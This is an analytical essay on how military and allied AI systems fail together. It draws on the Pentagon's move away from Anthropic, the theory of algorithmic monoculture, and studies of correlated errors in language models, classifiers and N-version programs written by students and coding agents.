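Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago". In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it unclear whether the military had stopped relying on Anthropic, but the reports they cite on its difficulty removing Claude date from March, six months before Michael spoke. Michael is not neutral either, since Anthropic was suing his department.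 A federal judge had ruled for Anthropic in one case in August, and a second case was still before the federal appeals court in Washington when he spoke.

In this episode, the Pentagon lost, or nearly lost, a service without any enemy action or technical fault. A disagreement over contract terms led one authority to remove a working model from every classified system at once, much as one order had taken every Patriot battery out of the war in April 2003. The Pentagon had six months to find replacements because it controlled the timing and the old model kept running. It might not have that long after a supplier's bankruptcy or a hacked update.

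Units received different models from different companies, while Palantir's platform and the data that Maven brings together stayed in place. An army would have had to list both its platform and its models to record what had changed and what had not.

Michael wanted several models so that the Pentagon could keep up with the best one as the lead changes hands. He called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and asked what would have happened if that model had fallen behind its rivals. He also said that troops preferred ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. Having several contracts serves the aim of keeping up well, but that aim does not require different units to use different models at the same time. If everyone moves to whichever model currently leads, the force has eight suppliers and one model per task. Even if units spread their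 work across suppliers, they would gain independent opinions only if the models make different mistakes, which has to be tested.

The inventory also goes out of date quickly. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt new frontier models (the most capable ones) within 30 days of their release, so an entry for the base model could be wrong a month after someone writes it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate new models has not kept pace with the number of cleared vendors.

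### Why everyone's best choice can hurt the group

Buyers who each sensibly choose the best model can still end up collectively worse off, like the two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's analysis of hiring. The effect is easiest to check with a numerical example in which two staffs choose targets as the firms choose candidates.

Suppose two allied staffs are hunting one mobile missile launcher among many possible sites. Each can strike one site. They choose in random order, and the second staff cannot choose the site the first has taken. Each staff's own analysts rank the correct site first 60% of the time, and the two teams err independently. A shared AI tool ranks it first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume the two teams of analysts never pick the same wrong site.

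If a staff and its ally both use the tool, the staff chooses first in half of cases and then hits with probability 70%. When it chooses second, it gets the runner-up and hits with probability 10%, so its average is 40%. If it relied on its own analysts while the ally used the tool, it would hit with probability 60% when choosing first. When choosing second, it would hit only if the tool had been wrong and its analysts were right, which has probability 18% (0.3 × 0.6), so its average would be 39%. The table gives all four cases.

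| A staff's chance of hitting the launcher | Ally relies on its own analysts | Ally uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on its own analysts | 42% | 39% |
| Uses the shared tool | 49% | 40% |

Each staff has a better chance with the tool, whatever its ally does, so both adopt it. They then destroy the launcher 80% of the time, compared with 84% if both had relied on their own analysts and 88% if one had used the tool and the other its analysts. But in the mixed case, the staff without the tool can raise its own chance from 39% to 40% by switching to it, which lowers the pair's chance from 88% to 80%. Neither staff would notice the loss in its own results.

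Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. And a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Suppose the algorithm starts at human accuracy and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own independent judgment. If the algorithm were perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm, so at some accuracy in between it is indifferent. At that point, against a rival with the algorithm, the firm does equally well with either method, averaged over choosing first and second. By the second condition, a firm using its own judgment would do better if its rival also used human judgment. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both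 firms strictly prefer it, but both would still do better if neither used it.

The range of accuracy in which this happens can be narrow. In the launcher example, with the runner-up's chance fixed at 10%, it runs from about 69% to 74%. Below 69%, a staff whose ally has the tool would rather keep its own analysts. Above 74%, two copies of the tool beat two teams of analysts, although one of each does better still until the tool's accuracy reaches about 83%.

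The losses from sharing an algorithm can also be small. In a case that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with its own evaluators. In another, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that when each firm chooses its adviser selfishly, the group still gets at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and advisers.

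Their argument compares the candidates the firms actually hire with those they would hire in the best arrangement. If earlier firms have already taken candidates worth at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the group already has that value. If not, firms that switched advisers could still have obtained more than half of it. Since no firm could gain by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

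The limit is less reassuring for war than for hiring, because two of its assumptions may fail there. First, it assumes that the tool is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. A good decoy violates this assumption because the tool will usually rank it above the real launcher, and the limit weakens as such errors become more common. Second, it assumes that no choice has negative value. A bad hire may at worst waste a salary, but a strike on a friendly unit is worse than no strike. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that when choices can have negative value, firms that all adopt the shared algorithm can end up with a combined loss where the best arrangement would have produced a gain.

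## Testing whether different models make the same mistakes

Even if an inventory shows that two allies use models from different companies, those models may misjudge the same cases, and then neither ally can catch the other's mistakes on those cases. To find out, testers have to give both models the same cases and compare the errors. Researchers have done this with hundreds of language models and dozens of image classifiers. They have usually found many more shared errors than they would expect if the models erred independently, though they disagree about the cause.

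### Measuring shared errors

Suppose an alliance tests two ship-recognition models from different companies on the same 1,000 satellite images, each showing one of four types of ship.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 840 |
| Only the first model wrong | 60 |
| Only the second model wrong | 60 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 10 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 30 |

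Two models each misidentify the ships in 100 of 1,000 images. If their errors were independent, we would expect both models to misidentify the ships in 10 of the same images (10% of 10%), but here they do so in 40.

The simplest measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong. Here they give the same wrong answer on 30 of the 40 images both got wrong, or 75%. If each model picked its wrong answers at random from *k* options, they would agree 1/(*k* − 1) of the time, which is 33% with four types of ship. When the figure is high, two mistaken systems will often seem to confirm each other. The figure does not measure how often both are mistaken. It would also be 75% if both models had been wrong on only four images and agreed on three.

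Error consistency measures whether the models err on the same images, whatever wrong answers they give:

*E* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the share of images on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *e* is the share expected if they err independently. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then *e* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). In the example *o* is 88% and *e* is 82%, so *E* is 0.33. For two equally accurate models, *E* equals the correlation *ρ* from the ten-battery example. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that such models behave as if one copied a share *E* of its answers, here a third, from the other and reached the rest independently. The measure is harder to interpret when one model is much more accurate, because their errors then cannot all coincide, and it is always zero if one model makes no errors.

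*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, combines both kinds of overlap in one number. It starts with *S*, the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. It then corrects for the value expected by chance, *S*₀:

*S*₀ = *h* × *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂)

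*κ* = (*S* − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀)

The two models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the fraction is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is. The factor *h* is how often two wrong answers to the same question match among all the other models in the study. It keeps a wrong answer that many models choose from counting as a special link between these two. In the ship example, *S* is 30/160, or 0.19. If *h* is 0.5, *S*₀ is 0.03 and *κ* is 0.17. A *κ* of 0 would mean no more shared error than chance. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, Tieman and Markou asked every question five times and compared all the pairings.

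### What tests of language models have found

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It uses their answers to multiple-choice exams, taken from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
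| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than expected at random, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair were associated with higher agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added about 0.07 to agreement and sharing a base architecture added about 0.08. On HELM, sharing a company added only 0.02.

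More accurate models also shared more errors. According to the same estimates, when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement on errors is about 0.05 higher on Hugging Face and more than 0.13 higher on HELM. At least on HELM, choosing two strong models was associated with a much larger increase in shared errors than choosing two models from one company. An armed force that buys from several leading suppliers will therefore probably have less variety in its models' mistakes than in its suppliers.

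Comparing wrong answers can correct an inventory that lists two models as separate when they make the same mistakes. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, so a buyer might have listed them as separate.

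They also had some models mark the answers of others. Each marker overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A headquarters that uses one language model to check a target list drawn up by another should expect the checker to miss some errors for the same reason.

Many of those models are now old. Tieman and Markou tested 38 newer ones, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks to find out whether ordinary writing reveals which models will fail together. Each model wrote 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and a file-compression program measured how many patterns two models' answers had in common. After an adjustment for the mix of characters, average *κ* was 0.167 among the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 among the least alike. Grouping the pairs by similarity of meaning instead gave nearly equal averages of 0.141 and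 0.139.

A force could use this to screen models without needing test cases with known answers. But the link is modest, and on six of the ten benchmarks, taken individually, the data were consistent with no link. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than the chance baseline, so the screening can rank candidates but cannot certify that two models are independent.

Other recent work also suggests that changing supplier does little to reduce shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 current models from nine companies. On a test covering a mixture of subjects, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

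*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. Errors by leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two Gemini models, but the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one may therefore add more variety than pairing two leading models. Some of the difference may come from a gap in accuracy between the paired models, which limits how closely their errors can match, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

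Sorting documents is closer to intelligence work than answering exam questions is. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models on three document-sorting tasks and found that they misclassified the same documents far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In one task, the two largest overlaps in errors were between runs of the same model with different prompts. If staff reword a question and get the same answer from the same model, that is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right.

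A few shared errors have visible causes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to four of 198 questions. In one case, all four gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, while the reference answer was per gram. They had made the same assumption about units, so a vote among them could not have caught the mistake.

### Forecasts of real events

Exam questions have fixed answers, but intelligence staff often have to judge what will happen next. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions, all since settled, from the public forecasting site Metaculus. A forecast's error is the probability the model gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the pairs and averaged 0.77. If the three models err by similar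 amounts, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

The models' training data may have included the answers to some of the older questions. Spiro removed the 27% of questions that looked suspicious, and the average correlation barely changed, at 0.78. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that the answer was yes. If analysts used such models to forecast attacks, they might get the same false alarm from each.

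The correlation of 0.77 is still a poor measure of a shared flaw. Suppose two forecasters, working independently, correctly give every event a 30% chance. Both forecasts are 70 points too low when an event occurs and 30 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1 although neither forecaster has made a mistake. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. The three models are also several generations old.

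### Hard questions or shared flaws?

The same problem affects the exam results. Models may fail together because they share data and methods, or because some questions are hard for anyone. In the ship example, suppose both models get the 750 clear images right and each independently misjudges 40% of the 250 hazy ones. Each is then wrong about 100 images and both are wrong about 40 (16% of 250), as in the table. Error consistency is 0.33, even though only the haze makes their errors correlated.

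Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. The challenge comes from inside the field, since Nikhil Garg worked on both papers and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the original theory of algorithmic monoculture. They used a model from educational testing, in which the chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

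Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these quantities from the answers, then looked for correlation that the quantities did not explain. Once the baseline accounted for item difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply and, for some pairs, became slightly negative.

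That result does not prove the models independent, because the only evidence that a question is hard is that models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, because questions that the whole family got wrong looked hard. As they added models from other companies, which could answer some of those questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they cannot tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the difference to show. But on Hugging Face, models cluster by developer rather than by subject, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture.

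Tieman and Markou's baseline addresses only part of the objection. Its factor *h* accounts for tempting wrong answers, but the rest of the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so a set of very hard questions can still raise *κ*.

The objection matters less to a commander than to a theorist. If haze makes both ship models fail on the same 40 images, the second model does not correct the first on those images, just as it would not if both had been trained on the same faulty archive. A planner who assumed the models failed independently would have expected only 10 joint failures. The commander needs the observed count, whatever caused the failures.

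The right remedy depends on the cause. If two models share a faulty archive, replacing one of them may help. If haze is to blame, a third model of similar skill will also fail on many of the same images, and the alliance would do better with radar, which works through haze. Comparing results with and without adjusting for how hard the images are helps to tell the two situations apart.

### What benchmark questions leave out

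None of these figures can serve as an estimate for radar, imagery or targeting, because every model on a leaderboard reads the same text. Two batteries with separate radars receive more varied inputs, but two headquarters that draw on one data feed may not. The published numbers could therefore be too high for some forces and too low for others.

Benchmarks also offer a short list of answers, whereas a radar system can miss an aircraft or report one that isn't there. The format affects the results even within one subject. When Chen gave models a set of graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, cases in which every model failed became more common.

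The measures weight all errors equally, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Confusing two types of enemy frigate may change little, but mistaking a ferry for a frigate could kill hundreds of people. The tests also don't include an opponent trying to cause errors. If an enemy uses decoys that fool both a model and its backup, the two could fail together more often in war than on a random sample of test questions.

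### Shared errors in image recognition

Image classifiers are closer to military sensors, and their errors also overlap. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that they erred on the same images more consistently than people did. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that errors overlapped as much between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them as they did within each group.

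Training data seems to matter more than network design in determining which errors models share. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two copies of one network design, trained on very different sets of images, shared fewer errors than two different designs trained on the same set. This is a good reason to list training data separately in an inventory. Using a different kind of model may also add variety. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that classifiers adapted from image generators made errors more like those of people, while ordinary classifiers made errors similar to one another's.

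More recent models that combine vision and language show a similar pattern. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined how little such models' answers change when part of a picture is blurred. In the three pairs of models it studied closely, joint errors were most common on pictures to which both models were insensitive. Two models tended to be insensitive to the same pictures more often if they came from the same family, though the difference was small on one benchmark.

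How much models' mistakes overlap depends heavily on the task. *HiBug2* (2025) sorted images into groups with common features and identified the tenth of groups on which each model did worst. For four systems that detect cars and pedestrians, these worst groups overlapped by 86% on average. For three image classifiers, the overlap was 31%. The researchers suspect that detection is harder in some scenes. A military force cannot apply the overlap measured on one task to another.

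The study closest to aerial reconnaissance used a single airborne image of farmland, with brightness recorded at 204 wavelengths for each pixel. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier, from classical statistical methods to recent neural networks, to label 16 types of land cover. In one run, all ten mislabeled the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. In 83% of their wrong answers on those pixels, the classifiers mistook one particular type of land cover for another, and they rarely made the reverse mistake. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the recorded wavelengths do not separate the two types clearly enough for any of the classifiers. Adding another classifier would probably not have corrected these errors, but using a sensor that measures something else might have. The exact numbers apply only to this scene.

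Their study also shows how a careless test can hide errors. When they chose test pixels at random, almost half lay next to a training pixel, and the classifiers appeared much more accurate than they did on separate areas. One classifier ranked third in the random test but eighth on the separate areas.

There is less direct evidence on radar images. *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested a GPT model on images made by synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes. The model misidentified the Airbus A220 most often, apparently because it favoured the similar A320. When researchers repeated a question, the model occasionally found the right answer but more often followed the same mistaken reasoning. The study tested only one model, so it cannot show whether others would make the same mistake, but it does show that asking one model several times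 is a poor substitute for an independent check.

### A test on a force's own cases

A force can test for itself whether two or more systems that do the same job make the same mistakes. It needs the systems and a set of cases with known answers, but not access to the suppliers' code.

1. **Collect the cases.** Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 per classifier. The force must know the truth from other evidence, such as exercises in which it placed the targets itself. The cases should come from places and dates that the suppliers did not use for training.
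2. **Include plenty of difficult ones.** Two systems that are right 99% of the time make about ten errors each in 1,000 cases, too few to compare. Klein and colleagues advise aiming for accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. Testers should label the difficult cases beforehand by conditions they can observe, such as haze, range or jamming. Before estimating failure rates in the field, they must weight the cases back to the mix that crews expect to meet.
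3. **Run the systems as crews use them,** with their own sensors and thresholds, and then again on one common feed. The difference shows how much variety comes from the sensors. With language models, testers should also change the wording and the order of the options. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a shared prompt, or one model's preference for certain answer letters, can create patterns that look like shared gaps in knowledge.
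4. **Add an outsider,** such as an older system or analysts working without the software. If every system under test shares a blind spot, only an outsider can show that the cases were not impossible.
5. **Count the outcomes for each pair,** as in the ship table, but keep hostile contacts called friendly apart from friendly contacts called hostile.
6. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Testers draw 1,000 cases at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the likely range.

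A detector can find one ship in an image and miss the next, so Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, count errors object by object and include false detections. For each image, they divide the number of objects that every detector got wrong by the total number of objects, real or falsely reported. One minus the average of this share across images is the best result any voting rule could achieve with those detectors. They tested the method only in a driving simulator, but the calculation is the same for ships or vehicles.

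The table shows how to interpret three possible results for the two ship models. Each model is wrong about 100 images, all of them among the 250 hazy ones. The baseline is 10 joint errors under plain independence and 40 after allowing for haze.

| Images both models got wrong | Errors by one model that the other got right | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 of 100 | The models fail on different hazy images, so each is a useful check on the other |
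| 40 | 60 of 100 | Haze explains the overlap; a different sensor would help more than another similar model |
| 75 | 25 of 100 | The models share something beyond haze; check their training data and base models |

With 1,000 images, a count of 40 has a likely range of about 28 to 52, which is narrow enough to tell these three results apart but not to tell 40 from 50. A force that needs finer distinctions has to collect more cases.

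The force should repeat the test whenever a supplier updates a model, and keep the cases secret so that no supplier can train on them. It should also run a separate set of cases with decoys and jamming, since the ordinary cases do not reflect an enemy's choices. If it relies on more than two systems, it should record which systems failed on each case because, as Chen proves, the pairwise correlations among three or more models do not determine how often all of them fail together.

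## Calculating the chance that several systems fail at once

The chance that all of an alliance's models will misjudge the same contact depends on how errors are spread across contacts. A force can calculate it from how hard each kind of contact is to judge and how often each kind appears. The method comes from 1980s research on how much safer N-version programming is than using a single program. In N-version programming, engineers write several programs separately to one specification, run them all and act on the majority's output.

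### Three allies and 10,000 contacts

Suppose three allies each use a model that labels radar contacts as hostile or friendly, and each model is wrong about 2% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three models are wrong about a given contact is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. If the models are identical, they are wrong about the same contacts, so the chance is 2%, or 1 in 50.

Suppose some contacts are harder than others. Each model errs on 11% of the hard contacts, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 1% of the rest, so its average error rate is still 2%. The models share no code, data or supplier, and within each group they err independently. Among the 1,000 hard contacts, the expected number that all three get wrong is 1,000 × 0.11³, or 1.33. The 9,000 easy contacts add only 0.009. The total, about 1.3, is 17 times what it would be if the models' errors were independent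 across all contacts.

The allies could also follow the majority of the three models. If each model has an error rate of *e*, at least two are wrong with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³. The majority is then wrong on 34 hard contacts and 3 easy ones, for a total of 36 when the figures are added before rounding.

| Contacts out of 10,000 | All three models wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.08 | 12 |
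| A tenth of contacts hard for every model | 1.3 | 36 |
| Identical models | 200 | 200 |

Voting still removes more than four-fifths of the errors, but it leaves three times as many as it would if the models' errors were independent. The correlation between any two models' errors is under 0.05, far below the 0.4 to 0.5 that testers have found between leading language models.

### Why separate development does not give independent failures

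Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this pattern in general terms. They imagined all the programs that developers might write for a task. The difficulty of a case *x*, written *θ*(*x*), is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, their programs are two independent draws from this population, so both fail on case *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all the cases that the programs will meet gives

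P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The average difficulty, E[*θ*], is the error rate of a typical program. Its square is the chance that two programs would both fail on a case if their failures were independent. The actual chance equals this square plus the variance of *θ*, which is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes separately built programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

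In the three-ally example, E[*θ*²] is 0.1 × 0.11² + 0.9 × 0.01², or 0.0013, so a given pair of models is wrong together on about 13 contacts in 10,000. If their errors were independent, that number would be 4. The other 9 come from the variance of *θ*, which is 0.0009. Dividing this variance by 0.02 × 0.98 gives the error correlation of 0.046.

When one model errs, the contact is more likely to be a hard one, so the other models are more likely to err too. Before any model judges it, a contact has a 10% chance of being hard. If the first model is wrong, that chance rises to 55%, and the second model's chance of error rises from 2% to 6.5%. If the second is also wrong, the chance that the contact is hard rises to 93%, and the third model's chance of error is 10.3%. Multiplying 2%, 6.5% and 10.3% gives the joint failure rate of 1.3 in 10,000.

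Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that difficulty in this sense depends on how developers build the programs. It therefore includes a gap in training data that most suppliers share, as well as fog or distance.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a vote would need. In one of their hypothetical examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. Because they assumed that some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

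Adding programs can make a vote less reliable. If more than half of all possible programs fail on a case, a vote among more of them is more likely to be wrong on that case. In another of their examples, the vote was most reliable with seven programs.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods on purpose. Each method has its own difficulty function, because a case that is hard for one may be easy for another. If *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the average error rates of methods A and B, then

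P(both fail) = *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ + Cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose one ally in the example switches to a different kind of sensor. Its model still errs on 2% of contacts, but the tenth of contacts that are hard for it does not overlap with the tenth that are hard for the other two. If all three allies used different methods and no contact was hard for more than one of them, simultaneous failures would be less likely than if their errors were independent.

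| Contacts out of 10,000 | All three models wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same hard contacts for all three | 1.3 | 36 |
| One ally has different hard contacts | 0.14 | 19 |
| Each ally has different hard contacts | 0.04 | 9 |

The last row is an ideal that no real force should assume. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the only negative covariance Littlewood and Miller calculated from data came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Data from programs with natural errors gave a positive covariance.

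A different method also has to be accurate enough. Suppose the third ally's new model is wrong about 6% of all contacts, hard or easy, while the other two keep their 2% error rate. All three would then be wrong about 0.8 times in 10,000, fewer than before. But a majority would be wrong about 35 times in 10,000, almost the same as with three similar models, so the extra variety would barely make up for the extra errors.

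### When an opponent chooses the contacts

These figures assume that a tenth of contacts are hard. An opponent who knows what makes a contact hard, such as flying low or in heavy rain, can send only hard contacts. Out of 10,000 of these, each model is wrong about 1,100 times, all three are wrong together about 13 times, and the majority is wrong about 336 times. A planner who relied on the average error rate of 2% and assumed independence would have expected all three to be wrong 0.08 times and the majority to be wrong 12 times.

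In this attack, the error correlation falls to zero because every contact is equally difficult. The models fail independently, yet all three fail together ten times as often as on the ordinary mix. A low correlation therefore does not protect against joint failure if the error rate is high on the contacts an enemy would choose.

The ally whose model finds different contacts hard would be more useful here than in peacetime. If the opponent sends only contacts that are hard for the other two models, all three are wrong about 1.2 times in 10,000, and at least two are wrong about 141 times in 10,000. The opponent would then have a reason to look for something that defeats both methods.

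If models err independently, majority voting raises the error rate when a decoy fools each model more than half the time. If the decoy fools each model 60% of the time, a majority vote of three models is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. They counted a test as a failure if any of the program's 241 outputs differed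 from those of a reference program.

The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

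About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams geographically did not prevent them. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

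Knight and Leveson warned that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they did not conclude that it was useless. They advised against depending on it where lives were at stake until more evidence was available. Littlewood and colleagues report that votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

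The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment were mostly students with little professional experience, and their programs ran to at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Eckhardt and Lee's theory gives a reason to expect that it would, since it predicts correlated failures when some cases are harder than others, as they are in most tasks.

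### AI agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same program from the original specification. They used five agent systems running 23 models from several companies. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests.

The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages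 and in programs from most of the agent systems. An alliance that bought software from different companies, written in different languages, could easily have ended up with several programs that contained it.

Majority voting did reduce failures when Ron and colleagues applied it to all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

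Their published counts support a narrower conclusion, that much of the improvement came from removing the effect of one unusually bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average, and any two programs that work correctly can outvote it.

Voting gave much less protection against the geometry mistake. Judging by the counts, 18 of the 48 programs appear to have failed on the same 419 or so tests. A program chosen at random therefore has a 37.5% chance of having the mistake, and a random group of three has a 31% chance of containing at least two such programs, enough to make the vote fail. If the 48 programs had kept their individual failure rates but failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million tests instead of 131.

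The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students' had, but this does not show that agents write more reliable programs than professionals do. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment. The repeat experiment also used only one specification and one program from each combination of agent system, model and language.

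### How much of the gain voting delivers

In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

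Single programs solved 88% of problems completely, votes among three solved 90%, and votes among five 91%. Voting captured only 43% of the possible improvement with three programs and 44% with five. When all three programs came from the same model, it captured 27%. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made very little. Failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs, than on ordinary ones.

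By the same measure, voting does better in the three-ally example. It reduces wrong verdicts from 200 to 36, while independence would have reduced them to 12, so it captures 87% of the possible improvement. If the allies' models captured only 43%, the vote would be wrong about 119 times. The 43% figure comes from contest problems rather than radar contacts, and the study left out the largest models, so it is a warning rather than an estimate. A force should expect voting to help, but should not count on the full improvement that independence would bring.

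An alliance should also compare the vote with its best single model, because a vote that includes weaker models may do worse than the strongest one alone. The most reliable combination in the study solved 97% of the problems, while its strongest model alone solved 98%.

### Estimating the inputs

For a real force, analysts can start from test cases that testers have already labelled by observable conditions. For each class of contact, they multiply the models' error rates to get the chance that all the models are wrong. They then weight each result by how often the force expects to meet that class and add up the weighted results.

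Littlewood and colleagues show why a regulator should treat the result as the lowest joint failure rate a force can claim. Contacts also vary in difficulty within each class, so the models will usually fail together more often than the calculation suggests. The table shows how much the joint failure rate depends on where the errors fall. In every row, each model errs on 2% of all contacts and 1% of the easy ones, so an ordinary acceptance test would give the same result for every row.

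| Share of contacts that are hard | Error rate on hard contacts | All three wrong, out of 10,000 | Majority wrong, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4 | 23 |
| 10% | 11% | 1.3 | 36 |
| 5% | 21% | 4.6 | 60 |
| 2% | 51% | 27 | 106 |

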